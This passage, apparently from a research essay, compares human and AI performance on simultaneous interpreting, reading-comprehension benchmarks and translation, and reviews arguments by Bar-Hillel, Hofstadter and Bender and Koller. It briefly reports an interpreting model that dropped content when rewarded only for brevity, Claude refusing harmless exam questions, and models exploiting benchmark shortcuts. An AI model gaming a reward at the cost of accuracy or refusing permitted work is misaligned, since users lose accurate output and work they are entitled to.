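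The last reward matters because a translation that takes longer to say than the original keeps falling further behind. In ByteDance's tests, one commercial product lagged by an average of 48 seconds when interpreting from Chinese into spoken English.

A model can also learn to save time by leaving things out, so low latency is of little value without evidence that the translation keeps the content. When the developers rewarded the model only for shorter speech, it cut the length by about a third and dropped much of the content. Its score on BLEURT, a trained metric, fell from 58.0 to 46.4 for English to Chinese. After they added the accuracy reward, the score returned to 58.1, and the speech was still about 15% shorter than at the start.

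Better training can reduce the delay without lowering quality. In Chinese-to-English interpreting, reinforcement learning cut the wait for the first translated text from 3.9 to 2.4 seconds, while the score from human raters rose from 75.1 to 79.5 out of 100.

Published delays depend on how developers measure them. ByteDance advertises a latency of about three seconds. Its report gives 2.3 to 2.7 seconds until the first translated speech, but an average lag of about five seconds. *A Practical Evaluation Method for Long-Form Simultaneous Speech-to-Speech Translation* (2026) reports longer delays for the same system on other material: 5.3 seconds from English to Chinese, 7.9 to German and 9.4 to Japanese.

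### Comparisons with human interpreters

Direct comparisons of human and machine interpreting are fairly rare, and the early ones were small. Ding describes a 2021 study in which Fantinuoli and Prandi used five two-minute extracts, each with a different interpreter. The interpreters were easier to understand, but the machine conveyed slightly more of the information.

In 2024, ByteDance researchers claimed human parity for CLASI, an interpreting system for English and Chinese. They compared it with a threshold for human performance from the research literature and did not test interpreters on the same speeches. *Seed LiveInterpret 2.0 Released*, ByteDance Seed's launch page for its 2025 system, describes the system's accuracy as close to that of human interpreters.

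The evidence for that description comes from samples of mostly unprepared speech, each about five minutes long. Human judges decided what share of the fragments of meaning conveyed the speaker's intention. For written output, the system scored 79.5% from Chinese to English and 70.1% from English to Chinese, while the best commercial rivals scored 53.2% and 42.0%. For spoken output, where a fragment also had to arrive in time and sound clear, the system scored 67.8% and 64.7%. The results tables include no human interpreters, so they show that the system outperformed other software but not how it compares with people.

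Ding's own test included 14 professional interpreters and 12 advanced students, all native speakers of Chinese. They interpreted English recordings of a prepared speech on AI by Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, and an interview with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. In February 2026, Ding ran the same audio through five machine systems (Tencent, Microsoft Teams, Youdao, iFlyrec and ByteDance's Doubao). Ding labelled them A to E in random order, so the results don't identify the products.

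Two experienced interpreters, one of them Ding, marked errors of meaning. Each major error counted as 1 point and each minor error as 0.2. The table gives each system's total (lower is better) and, in brackets, how many of the 26 interpreters it beat.

| System | Speech, part 1 | Speech, part 2 | Interview, part 1 | Interview, part 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 7.0 (22) | 7.0 (21) | 14.4 (3) | 17.4 (6) |
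| E | 8.8 (19) | 10.8 (16) | 15.6 (2) | 14.4 (10) |
| C | 10.4 (18) | 15.8 (9) | 15.0 (2) | 18.2 (4) |
| D | 26.2 (0) | 28.0 (0) | 20.8 (0) | 23.4 (0) |
| A | 29.8 (0) | 34.8 (0) | 20.8 (0) | 22.4 (0) |

The professionals averaged 7.9 errors on the first part of the interview and 9.1 on the second, while the students averaged 11.8 and 15.7. The best system on the second part did slightly better than the average student but much worse than the average professional. In a survey, 13 of the 14 professionals described their usual work as mostly unscripted or an even mix of scripted and unscripted, so the interview may be closer to the work they normally do.

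The human lead was more consistent in the quality of the Chinese. Professionals averaged 71 out of 100 on the speech and 74 on the interview, while System E, the best machine on this measure, averaged 67.5 and 57.5. No system outscored any interpreter on the interview, though System E tied with seven of them on the first part.

Some conditions favoured the machines. The interpreters learned the topic only when they arrived and had no material to prepare from. The systems could revise their text on screen, and Ding scored the final version without measuring how long it took to appear. But the interpreters had help from an automatic transcript in half of their performances. The contrast between speech and interview remained when Ding compared the systems separately with interpreters who had this help and with those who didn't.

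The study can't show that spontaneity alone caused the difference, because it used only one recording of each kind. The interview also had more than one speaker and was faster, at about 170 words a minute compared with 140 for the other recording.

The causes of the errors are a better guide to what might improve. Speech recognition caused four of System B's five major errors in the second part of the speech, but only two of its 11 in the first part of the interview. The study didn't sort the other nine by cause, but Ding suggests that the stronger systems may be unable to use context beyond the sentence. For example, when Amodei described steady progress in AI as a "march", four of the five systems translated the word as the month.

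Stronger language models should avoid many such mistakes, and Gemini's WMT25 results suggest that software can translate casual speech well when it has the whole recording. The human lead in the interview may therefore come partly from the limits of these live products. It is still unclear whether humans would keep that lead over a stronger model working at the same speed.

### Omissions and distortions

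Interpreters under time pressure leave things out, often on purpose. They drop a repeated phrase or the least important item in a list to keep up with the main point. In the second part of the speech, the eight best interpreters averaged 5.9 minor omissions and 4.5 missing list items each. System B made no omissions of either kind, but it seriously distorted the meaning four times, while those interpreters did so 1.2 times on average.

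In the first part of the interview, the three best systems had about the same error totals as four of the weaker interpreters, but a different mix of errors. The systems averaged 11 major distortions and 0.3 major omissions, while the interpreters averaged 5.8 and 5.5.

Ding argues that distortions may be riskier than omissions, because an omission leaves the listener with less information, while a distortion can give them wrong information with no sign that it is wrong. This is plausible, but the study didn't test what listeners understood. Omissions can also be dangerous, for instance if the missing list item is a drug the patient must not take. They also aren't always deliberate. The eight weakest interpreters on the second part of the speech averaged nine major omissions, compared with 1.5 for the eight strongest.

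Matching an interpreter is a different standard from matching a translator, who has time to include everything. A machine does not share the limits of human working memory, so it can include more of the source than an excellent interpreter does, but it can still be less reliable. Ding cites a 2026 study by Pan and Seeber in which four machine systems covered more of the source than professionals did. Pan and Seeber caution that their measure can count skilful compression as omission.

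Automatic metrics have the same difficulty. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EviSI*, warn that BLEU and COMET may not consistently distinguish a faithful adaptation from an error. They instead use an LLM judge with criteria they developed with professional interpreters. For English to Chinese, it ranked the systems in the same overall order as human raters did, but ranking machines correctly doesn't establish that it would score a human interpreter fairly.

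### Repair, turn-taking and clarification

In Ding's test, the interpreters worked from recordings, so they couldn't ask a speaker to repeat or explain anything, as they could in a conversation. Suppose a patient tells a doctor, "I take two of the white ones." An interpreter who doesn't know whether this means two at once or two a day can ask before translating. A system that has to produce a translation immediately may guess, and the doctor and patient may not notice.

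Turn-taking is another gap. None of the five systems that Ding tested marked a change of speaker in its translation. ByteDance trained its system to tell speakers apart, and its report illustrates a conversation between a Chinese speaker and an English speaker. However, ByteDance did not include a separate score for this ability in its results tables.

Repair can mean handling a speaker's correction or correcting one's own mistake. Ding cites a Polish–English study in which a speaker changed course mid-sentence. Accredited interpreters edited the sentence as they went, while the machines produced incoherent or drastically shortened output. Systems with written output can correct their own mistakes by quietly replacing a wrong word on the screen. A spoken translation can't be taken back, so the interpreter has to decide whether a correction is worth the interruption. Sperber and colleagues,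 whom Ding also cites, concluded in 2025 that only human interpreters could adapt their way of recovering from errors to the situation.

A fairer test would use live conversations with a practical goal, such as role-played medical appointments. Researchers could check whether the patient left with the right instructions and how many misunderstandings the interpreter or the system caught. People would probably do better in such a test today, but that wouldn't make their lead permanent. An LLM can already ask a question in a text chat, but a live system would also have to recognise, within a second or two, that it had misunderstood something important enough to justify interrupting the conversation.

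## Tests of reading and language understanding

The live interpreting systems that translated Amodei's "march" as the month made an error in interpreting the English, which better Chinese would not have fixed. Researchers can test understanding separately from translation by having people and machines read a short text and answer questions about it. Machines passed or nearly passed the best-known English tests between 2018 and 2021. Many researchers still refused to call this understanding, because flaws in the tests helped the machines and the human scores were often poor estimates of what people can do.

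| Test | Task | Human score | When a machine passed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | Find the answer to a question in a paragraph | 82.3% exact match | January 2018 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | The same, but some questions have no answer | 86.8% exact match | March 2019 |
| GLUE | A set of English tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another | 87.1 | Later in 2019 |
| Winograd schemas | Decide what a pronoun refers to | About 95% | Close by November 2019, at 90.1% |
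| SuperGLUE | Ten harder English tasks | 89.8 | By early 2021 |

### Finding answers in a paragraph

*SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) presented more than 100,000 questions that crowd workers wrote about paragraphs from Wikipedia. Every answer is a stretch of text from the paragraph. For example, one paragraph mentions precipitation "that falls under gravity", and the question is "What causes precipitation to fall?" To select "gravity", the reader has to see that "under" introduces a cause here.

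SQuAD has two scores, exact match and F1. Exact match is the share of answers that are identical to an accepted answer. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It equals 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of selected words that are in the accepted answer and R is the share of the accepted answer's words that the reader selected. Suppose the accepted answer is "monsoon trough" and the reader selects "movement of the monsoon trough". Scoring ignores "the", so P is 2/4, R is 1 and F1 is 0.67, while the exact match score is zero.

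At least three crowd workers answered each test question. To calculate the human score, the researchers treated the second worker's answer as the human attempt and the other answers as correct. People scored 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1 in the original version. Most of the mismatches were like the monsoon example, where two people agreed on the answer but not on which words to include. Human exact match therefore largely measures how often people choose the same words. A machine trained on tens of thousands of these answers can learn which words crowd workers usually include.

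In January 2018 two systems passed the human exact match score, which was 82.304 in version 1.1 of the test. Fortune's *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018) gives Alibaba's score as 82.44 and Microsoft's as 82.650. On F1, Alibaba's system scored 88.6 and people scored 91.2, so the system was ahead only on exact match, where people lost credit for including extra words. In Full Fact's *Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018), the test's creator said that even elementary school reading tests were harder.

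Many SQuAD questions require little more than finding the right sentence. Rajpurkar and colleagues examined 192 of them and found that only 13.6% required the reader to combine sentences. Their simple program, which had an F1 score of 51%, still picked the correct sentence 79.3% of the time.

The 2017 paper *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* exploited this weakness by adding a distracting sentence to each paragraph. To take an invented example, the paragraph about precipitation might gain the sentence "Static electricity causes confetti to fall." The correct answer is still "gravity", but a system that looks for wording close to the question may choose "static electricity". Across 16 systems, such additions cut the average F1 from 75% to 36%.

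*Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, which added over 50,000 questions that look answerable but aren't, often because the writer replaced a word with its opposite or swapped one name for another. A system that scored 86% F1 on the old version scored 66% on the new one. People scored 86.8% on exact match, this time based on a majority vote over several answers per question. Gradient Flow's *An intuitive overview of recent advances in automated reading comprehension, Part I* dates the first system score above 87 to March 2019, nine months after the test's release. By June 2021, the best system on the SQuAD leaderboard had 90.9%.

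### GLUE, SuperGLUE and their human scores

GLUE, released in 2018, combined several tasks so that a system could not succeed by mastering one format. In one task, the system decides whether one sentence follows from another. In an invented example, "The museum closed in March and has not reopened" does not support "Visitors can enter the museum today."

*Human vs. Muppet* (2019) reports an average human score of 87.1 on the GLUE benchmark, from crowd workers who had only brief training. On 24 May 2019 the best system scored 83.9. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) report in *SuperGLUE* that systems passed the human score later that year. They had already built a harder replacement, and systems passed the human score on that benchmark in less than two years. AI Index (2021) lists Microsoft's DeBERTa at 90.3, compared with a human average of 89.8.

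Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, examined where such human scores on natural language understanding (NLU) tests came from. For six of SuperGLUE's ten tasks, five paid workers answered 100 randomly chosen test questions, and their majority answer counted as the human answer. The machines answered the full test set. In the task with yes–no questions about a passage, the human sample was about 3% of that set.

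People scored 89.0% on the yes–no task, but with only 100 questions, their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 81% to 94%. That range includes the 92.4% scored by the best of the five leading machines that Declerck and colleagues list. DeBERTa's half-point lead on the overall average is also too small to show that it was better than the workers, let alone better than careful readers.

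Low pay may have lowered some human scores. Workers on a task that required common-sense knowledge earned $3.60 an hour and scored 91.7, nearly five points below the best machine. On another reading task, whose pay is unknown, four annotators labelled possible answers true or false and were wrong 18.2% of the time.

Some of the official answers are also wrong or doubtful. One passage explains that shower gel is an acceptable substitute for shampoo, and the question is whether it's bad to wash your hair with shower gel. The official answer is yes. A careful reader would answer no and lose a point, but a machine may gain one if it has picked up a pattern in the data that happens to lead to "yes".

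The SuperGLUE baseline also favoured people in one way, by using a majority vote, which is usually more accurate than a single person's answer. If five workers are each right 85% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 97% of the time. But the workers were a rather weak sort of participant, and it is hard to tell which effect is larger. Declerck and colleagues concluded that the evidence did not show machines to be superhuman, but thought it could not show that people were still better either.

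The leading systems in 2023 had been trained on examples of each task. ChatGPT, without that training, scored only 58.0 on a SuperGLUE task that involves choosing the more plausible alternative. People had scored 100, and the best system trained for the task had scored 99.4. A high score on a test with its own training set was therefore weak evidence that a system could read other material.

### Winograd schemas

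The computer scientist Hector Levesque hoped to prevent such shortcuts through the design of the questions. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two, and that difference changes what a pronoun refers to. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, give the standard example:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large.
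- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big," "it" refers to the trophy, but if "big" is changed to "small," "it" refers to the suitcase. A fixed rule, such as choosing the nearest noun, gets exactly one sentence in each such pair right. Levesque proposed this test, the Winograd schema challenge, in 2010, assuming that a program would need common sense to do much better.

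Kocijan and colleagues put human accuracy on Winograd schemas at around 95%. At a competition in 2016, six systems tried a preliminary set of pronoun problems, most of them taken from books, and the best got 58%. On the schemas themselves, language models reached 72.5% in May 2019 and 90.1% that November, still a little below the human level. By 2023, the best system in Declerck and colleagues' table had 98.6% on SuperGLUE's version of the task, on which a majority vote of paid workers scored 100%.

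Several researchers had expected machines to pass the test without much progress in common sense. In 2011 Douglas Hofstadter warned that engineers would look for "clever tricks" that worked on this one type of sentence. Eduard Hovy predicted that a bright graduate student could solve it, and Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the first system to do much better than chance.

Some schemas can be solved by word association. In one, a tree crashes through a roof in a storm, and the speaker has to get "it" repaired or removed. People often write about repairing roofs and removing trees, so a program can choose correctly without reasoning about the storm. Researchers found 37 such sentences among the 273 in the standard set. A program that solved all 37 and guessed on the rest would score only about 57%, so these associations can't explain a score of 90%.

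Other explanations are harder to rule out. Most of the schemas had been on the web since about 2011, so language models could have encountered them in training. Kocijan and colleagues also cite experiments by Elazar and colleagues, in which accuracy dropped significantly after changes to the scoring, the training and the form of the task. Under one stricter scoring method, a system gets credit only when it gets both sentences of a pair right. If errors are independent, a system that gets 90% of single sentences right will get 81% of pairs right, compared with 25% for random guessing.

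### Right answers for the wrong reasons

The clearest shortcuts were in tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Crowd workers wrote many of the sentences, and they often made a contradiction by adding a negative word, so a model could learn to answer "contradiction" whenever it saw one. Declerck and colleagues describe models that did surprisingly well on several of these tests without seeing the first sentence of the pair. Google's BERT, a 2018 language model, seemed to have near-human accuracy, but its accuracy fell to chance or below on examples where the usual cues pointed to the wrong answer.

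Memorised answers were another problem. On WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, a model's accuracy fell from 76% to below 2% when researchers counted only questions and answers absent from the training data.

Some philosophers argue that no test score could establish understanding. The criticisms here are more limited, because better tests can address them. They also concern fairly small models, mostly from 2018 to 2021. BERT relied on negative words, but a 2026 model may not, so the remaining human lead has to be measured on newer tests.

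### Puzzles and writing in other languages

The tests described so far are all in English. In 2023, when machines had long since passed people on SuperGLUE, people were still ahead on every task in XTREME, a test that covers dozens of languages. Declerck and colleagues put the overall human lead over the best system at 8 points.

*Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 LLMs on puzzles from the 2024 International Linguistics Olympiad, a contest for high school students. In one puzzle, the solver has to infer the rules of Hadza, a language of Tanzania, from translated phrases and work out how to say "the male impalas' horns". The solver needs no prior knowledge of Hadza. The puzzles' instructions came in 15 languages.

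Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the models, averaging 36.3 points out of 100, while the student who won the olympiad scored 79. The comparison is rough because human judges marked the student's work, whereas the models' translations received credit for matching sequences of characters, which is probably more generous. The winner was also an exceptional student. According to Kocmi and colleagues, the best model score would barely have earned a bronze medal, though even that is probably beyond most adults. These scores are from 2025, and AI systems have since proved results such as the generalized Riemann hypothesis, so the human lead on these puzzles may well be gone.

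The more lasting lesson may be how much the scores changed with the language of instruction. Claude 4 scored 24.6 points on the puzzles in English and 35.5 on the same puzzles in Portuguese. Gemini scored highest in Korean, at 40.9, and lowest in Chinese, at 28.8. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that some of this variation may be what would ordinarily appear if a model tried the same puzzle twice in the same language.

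In another part of the study, people rated the models' answers to open-ended questions in ten languages on a scale from 1 to 7. GPT-4.1 did best overall, with 6.24 for following instructions, 6.20 for coherence and 5.94 for naturalness. All 16 models rated by people scored lowest on naturalness. Summaries of customer reviews in several languages had a similar weakness, partly because models used the wrong dialect or left quotations untranslated. Nobody rated answers by human writers, so these scores can't show whether humans would do better. They do suggest that by 2025 the best models had more trouble sounding native in other languages than understanding the request.

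### Accuracy on easy questions

The most demanding recent test of basic reliability uses questions that most people can answer in a minute or two. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, wrote them as follows:

1. The researchers, who work at Google, wrote simple questions, some with images. They kept a question only if at least one of five models failed it in four tries.
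2. Four people answered each question without a calculator, web search or AI. The researchers dropped any question that fewer than three of them got right.
3. They added close variants of each question, for example with other names or a different layout, and removed families of questions with faults.

The final test has 544 questions, in 136 families of four. One question is about how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. Others involve tracking an object through several moves or listing letters in a given order.

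The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. People averaged 90.8% on the 136 original questions, but the researchers had raised that average by removing the questions that several people got wrong. People averaged 80.3% on all 315 candidate questions, and a reviewer attributed nearly all of the errors to the people, not to faulty questions. For example, three of the four raters left out or added a letter when listing the capital letters in a sentence.

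The best models are therefore more accurate on average than unaided people, even on questions that the researchers chose because people found them easy and at least one mid-2026 model got them wrong.

Some old weaknesses persist. In about 8% of the wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or answered the familiar version of a puzzle despite a changed detail, much as earlier systems were misled by distracting sentences in SQuAD. The share is approximate because an LLM classified the errors. These errors made up less than 1% of all the 18 models' answers.

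The exam has only 12 questions on sarcasm, hints and the practical intent behind a remark, so it provides little evidence about implied meaning. The Last Translation Benchmark provides more, since many of its examples depend on slang, metaphor or cultural references, and models often missed the problem unless a rule identified it. Its examples are also short, as are SQuAD's paragraphs, so a high score on any of these tests doesn't establish that a model can follow an unreliable narrator through a whole novel.

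### Consistency as a separate measure

A model may answer a question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next, and average accuracy doesn't show this inconsistency. Kelly and colleagues had each model answer every question six times. If c of the six answers are correct, the chance that four answers drawn at random from the six are all correct is C(c,4)/C(6,4), where C(n,4) is the number of ways to choose four items from n. With five correct answers out of six, accuracy is 83%, but this chance is 5/15, or 33%.

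The main consistency score is the product of a model's chances of answering each of the four questions in a family correctly, so a model gets full credit for a family only if it answers all four correctly every time.

| Model | Accuracy on one try | Consistency, all questions | Consistency, reasoning and language | Consistency, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 88.9% | 90.2% |
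| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 88.9% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 83.7% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 79.6% | 51.5% |

The top five models averaged 85.8% on consistency. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are less than seven points apart on single tries but 29 points apart on consistency. About four of those 29 points come from Claude's refusals to answer harmless questions, which count as failures.

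Kelly and colleagues did not measure human consistency, so the drop from 97% to 86% does not show a human advantage. Getting all 16 answers in a family right requires getting the original question right on the first attempt, which the raters did 90.8% of the time, so their average consistency couldn't exceed about 91%. If their mistakes were independent and equally likely on every question, it would be only 0.908¹⁶, or 21%.

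*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) gives some reason to expect a figure between these extremes. In one experiment, people answered everyday reasoning questions, such as where Chicago is if Ali faces it and then turns right. When the questions they had got wrong were repeated, their new answers were moderately consistent with their earlier ones. Human errors thus seem to be partly stable misunderstandings and partly slips.

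GPT-6.2 Astra's 92.4% is slightly above the highest score the average rater could have reached, though its margin of error is about four points. The other leading models could be behind people or well ahead of them. A person with a calculator and a reason to check each answer would surely do better than these raters, so the exam results don't rule out that careful people still outperform the models.

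Different models often fail on the same variant of a question. In one family of four questions about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, which received 78 wrong answers out of 108. The other three questions received 11 wrong answers in total. A second model checking the first will therefore miss some of these errors. A human checker may catch more of them, because people and models find different kinds of question difficult.

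### Understanding that depends on seeing

That difference is clearest with images. Across all the candidate questions, people were most accurate on vision (84%) and least accurate on mathematics and rule-following (76%). The models showed the opposite pattern on the final questions, scoring 83% on vision and 98% on mathematics and rule-following. Because the two sets of questions differ, we can compare the order of the categories but not the percentages.

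Visual perception errors account for 73% of the models' wrong answers. The usual mistakes were misjudging a position or direction and miscounting objects, often partly hidden ones. Questions with images make up 58% of the exam, so a large share was expected, but the models still got them wrong about twice as often as text questions.

More reasoning time helps much less with images than with text. A model that has misread a picture can reason at length from the wrong facts. Reducing Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort lowered its consistency by 42 points on mathematics and rule-following but by only 3 on vision.

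*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) reports a far larger human lead on tasks that require scanning an image closely, such as counting tangled loops. Three people averaged 96.1% on its 85 questions, while GPT-5.5, the best of six models from mid-2026 or earlier, scored 10.6%. Three people are a small sample, but a gap of 85 points is much too large to be due to chance.

Visual tasks like these are quite different from reading, but language often refers to things that only an image shows. A translator may need to see who is speaking, which object "that one" refers to, or whether a speaker is joking. The lack of this visual information may explain part of the human lead over the text-only PseudoRef on spoken material at WMT26.

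The human lead in perception has the best evidence of the possible leads on these tests, but it may not last long. GPT-6 Astra's consistency on vision was 73.9%, and GPT-6.2 Astra's is 90.2%, about the same as its score on reasoning and language. Kelly and colleagues finished collecting the questions before either model came out, so the improvement does not come from choosing questions that the older model had failed.

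## Expert arguments that the human lead will last

No single test can show that people will always translate better than machines, so experts who expect a lasting lead rely on arguments about what translation requires. The best-known arguments appeared between 1960 and 2020, and later systems have undermined at least one premise of each. Arguments about rare errors and legal responsibility have held up better, partly because they don't depend on people being better translators.

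### Bar-Hillel and the box in the pen

In 1951 the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel became the first person to earn a living from research on machine translation. Nine years later he called its main goal a dream. Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, described a boy named John who is looking for his toy box and finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." His argument has four premises:

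1. Readers know that "pen" means a playpen here because a toy box fits into a playpen but not into a writing pen.
2. Dictionaries and the surrounding text don't supply that fact, so a machine would need a "universal encyclopedia" as well.
3. Nobody can build one, because people know an unlimited number of facts. Someone who sees eight chairs in a room also knows that there are more than five and fewer than nine, and infers this when necessary instead of storing it.
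4. Such sentences occur at least occasionally, even if a whole scientific article may contain none.

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel concluded that, for the foreseeable future, no machine could match a qualified translator unless a human edited its output. In places he went further and ruled out any "existing or imaginable program".

The mathematician Warren Weaver suggested in 1949 that enough surrounding words would determine what an ambiguous word means. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for an intelligent reader. LLMs have largely vindicated Weaver. They learn by predicting words from the words around them, and so absorb much of what an encyclopedia contains without anyone entering the facts one by one.

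The pen sentence itself is no longer a good test. In *You, human*, an article for the magazine of Britain's Institute of Translation and Interpreting, Farrell (2024) reported that GPT-4 translated "pen" into Italian as "penna", the writing tool, while Google Translate and DeepL chose "recinto", an enclosure for animals. *Language models imply world models* (2026), a post on the blog The Universe of Discourse, reports that Claude, when asked about the sentence, answered that "pen" was probably a playpen or animal pen because a box wouldn't fit inside a writing pen. The post also notes that Claude had presumably seen Bar-Hillel's example in training.

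Bar-Hillel expected someone to find a trick for his sentence and predicted that the trick would fail on the next one. The computer scientist Ernest Davis has collected such sentences since 2016. In "The soup is hot because it contains jalapenos", "hot" should become "picante" (spicy) in Spanish, but ChatGPT wrote "caliente" (high in temperature). *Machine Translate fails on simple sentences* (Davis, 2023) lists 20 checks. ChatGPT failed 13 and Bing Chat, probably running GPT-4, failed 10. Davis chooses sentences that current systems mistranslate, so these are not general failure rates, and he reports steady improvement. Contributors to the *Last Translation Benchmark* (2026) were still finding such sentences.

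Many of the newer failures have a different cause from the one Bar-Hillel described. As with the two nurses, the model probably has the relevant fact but doesn't apply it. Bar-Hillel's third premise has proved wrong in practice, but his first still describes the kind of sentence that systems get wrong.

His conclusion also depends on comparing the machine with a translator who never misreads a sentence. Qualified translators do misread sentences, so a machine can match them while still making some serious errors. Margaret Masterman (1959), a language researcher in Cambridge, saw the argument before its formal publication and defended the more modest aim of "reasonably idiomatic" automatic translation. Current systems have gone well past that aim for the larger languages.

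Farrell thinks that Bar-Hillel is still right. His own example is the Italian sentence "Brian di Nazareth è un film del 1979". The film's English title is *Monty Python's Life of Brian*, and GPT-4 got it wrong each time he tried. He argues that machines use only the neighbouring words, while people also know the situation and culture around a text. But a system that can search the web could look up the English title, as a careful translator would, so the example is better evidence about 2024 products than about a permanent limit.

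### Hofstadter's change of mind

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who has translated Pushkin's verse novel *Eugene Onegin*, wrote an essay for The Atlantic shortly before Microsoft's 2018 parity claim (text also in ArtsJournal, *The Shallowness of Google Translate*, 2018). He argued that a translator turns the source into ideas, images and memories, then looks for words in the other language to express them, whereas Google Translate only related words to other words. In his view, more data and larger networks would give it better statistics but no ideas, so they would not bring it closer to understanding.

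Hofstadter chose test passages that a translator has to understand to translate well. One describes a couple who own two of everything, including "his car and her car". French possessives agree with the thing owned, so Google's "sa voiture et sa voiture" doesn't show whose car is whose. In a German passage about the University of Vienna, female scholars ("Wissenschaftlerinnen") were out of the question as teachers, which Google translated as "scientists did not question anyway". In a Chinese memoir, Google translated the title of an aide to the emperor as "South study walking". Hofstadter didn't know that term either and had to research it on Chinese websites.

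Hofstadter denied picking unusually hard passages and said that Google Translate blundered on nearly every paragraph he chose from the books he was reading. But he didn't compare it with other human translators, and he dismissed attempts to measure translation quality as pseudoscience. The blog post *Doug Hofstadter, Flight, and AI* (2018) accepts that Google Translate usually fell short of good human translators but disputes other parts of his essay.

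The weakest premise was the prediction that scale would not help. *Making AI meaningful again* (2019) repeats some of the same sentences but defends a stronger version, that nobody could list all the contexts that affect meaning and label them in the training data. That is true, but LLMs learn from context without such labels.

Hofstadter always thought machine understanding was possible, since he regards the brain as a kind of machine, but he thought it was extremely far away. In 2023 he told the podcast host Amy Jo Kim, in *Doug Hofstadter*, that some of his core beliefs were collapsing, and he gave better translation as one reason. He also rejected the view that a chatbot's output is inherently meaningless. He said that symbols have meaning when they consistently track things in the world, and that the new systems' words did this to a great extent. When Horgan (2025) asked him in *Hofstadter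 on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza* whether AI still frightened him, Hofstadter said it did.

Hofstadter's most recent case for human language skill, *Why Learning a Language Still Matters* (2026), has a different basis. He grants that AI can help anyone read and write in almost any language, but objects to what people lose by relying on it. Chinese readers have sent him emails in flawless English, which he finds as false as a doctored video of himself dancing salsa like a professional. He would refuse an injection that made his Chinese as good as a native speaker's. These reasons to learn a language would apply even if machines translated perfectly.

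One expert's change of mind carries some weight, though it doesn't measure translation quality, because he had wanted the opposite to be true. In 2018 he wrote that seeing human translators become relics would leave him permanently sad.

He also said he would bow out if a machine wrote an artistic novel in witty, rhyming English iambic tetrameter. The Nabokov scholar Brian Boyd wrote in a blurb for a 2026 book that AI can now translate Pushkin as artistically as human translators other than Nabokov. Blurbs are written to sell books, and translating a verse novel is a different task from inventing one, so Boyd's claim doesn't show that a machine has passed Hofstadter's test.

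### Form without meaning

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave a more general argument in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020):

1. The meaning of an expression connects its form, such as letters or sounds, with something outside language, chiefly what the speaker intends to convey.
2. A language model trained only on text has access only to form.
3. Nobody can learn a connection from one side of it alone.

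"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) argues that a language model trained only on text cannot learn meaning, however much text it receives. In the paper's thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns which replies usually follow which messages, then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. The octopus manages small talk well, but then the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus can't work out any useful advice because it has never encountered a bear or a stick.

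Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill disputed the first premise in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022). In their view, much of a concept's meaning lies in its role among other concepts. A person understands "mortgage", for example, mainly through its relations to loans, houses, interest and debt, and text contains a great deal about those relations. They argued that nobody can tell whether a model has meanings from its training data alone, and that researchers would have to study how the model's internal states relate to one another.

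Centrone, Perini Brogi and Reifberger (2024), in *Machine Translation*, reach a similar position from Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that the meaning of a word is its use. In their example, "He saw her duck. She was afraid of the football hitting her," a system that has learned how people use these words can treat "football" as a sign that "duck" is a verb. Centrone and colleagues claim only that LLMs' performance calls older objections into question, which leaves open whether anything like human understanding lies behind it.

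Other linguists still defend the limit. ICREA's *Does your favorite Large Language Model really grasp what you ask it?* describes a study in which people answered almost perfectly when asked, for instance, whether one character had deceived another. LLMs did worse as a group, and the researchers concluded that the ability to anchor words in the real world cannot emerge from statistics. A test of particular models can't establish that. Some of the models did considerably better than others, which is a reason to expect further improvement.

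The second premise no longer fits the leading systems, since developers train them on images, sound and human feedback as well as text. Bender and Koller accepted that a model might learn meaning from data that connects language to the world. Their argument may therefore be correct about text-only models but not apply to the systems that now compete with translators.

The argument supports a lasting human lead in translation only if a system without understanding must translate worse. The octopus fails because it has to invent advice about an unfamiliar situation. A translator only has to put the islander's plea into another language, and may do that well without knowing how to fight a bear. Lack of understanding should hurt translation most on new material, such as recent slang or an unfamiliar joke, so if the argument is right, a human lead is more likely to last there than on ordinary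 text.

### Translating for a purpose and an audience

Many translation theorists hold that a translation is good or bad only for a purpose. A safety notice for engineers, for example, needs different wording from one for children. The text often doesn't state the purpose, so a translator who has spoken to the client seems to have an advantage over a program that receives only the text. Hofstadter similarly complained in 2018 that Google Translate had no model of its readers' knowledge, whereas he had explained the German "Habilitation", a university teaching qualification, because English readers wouldn't know it.

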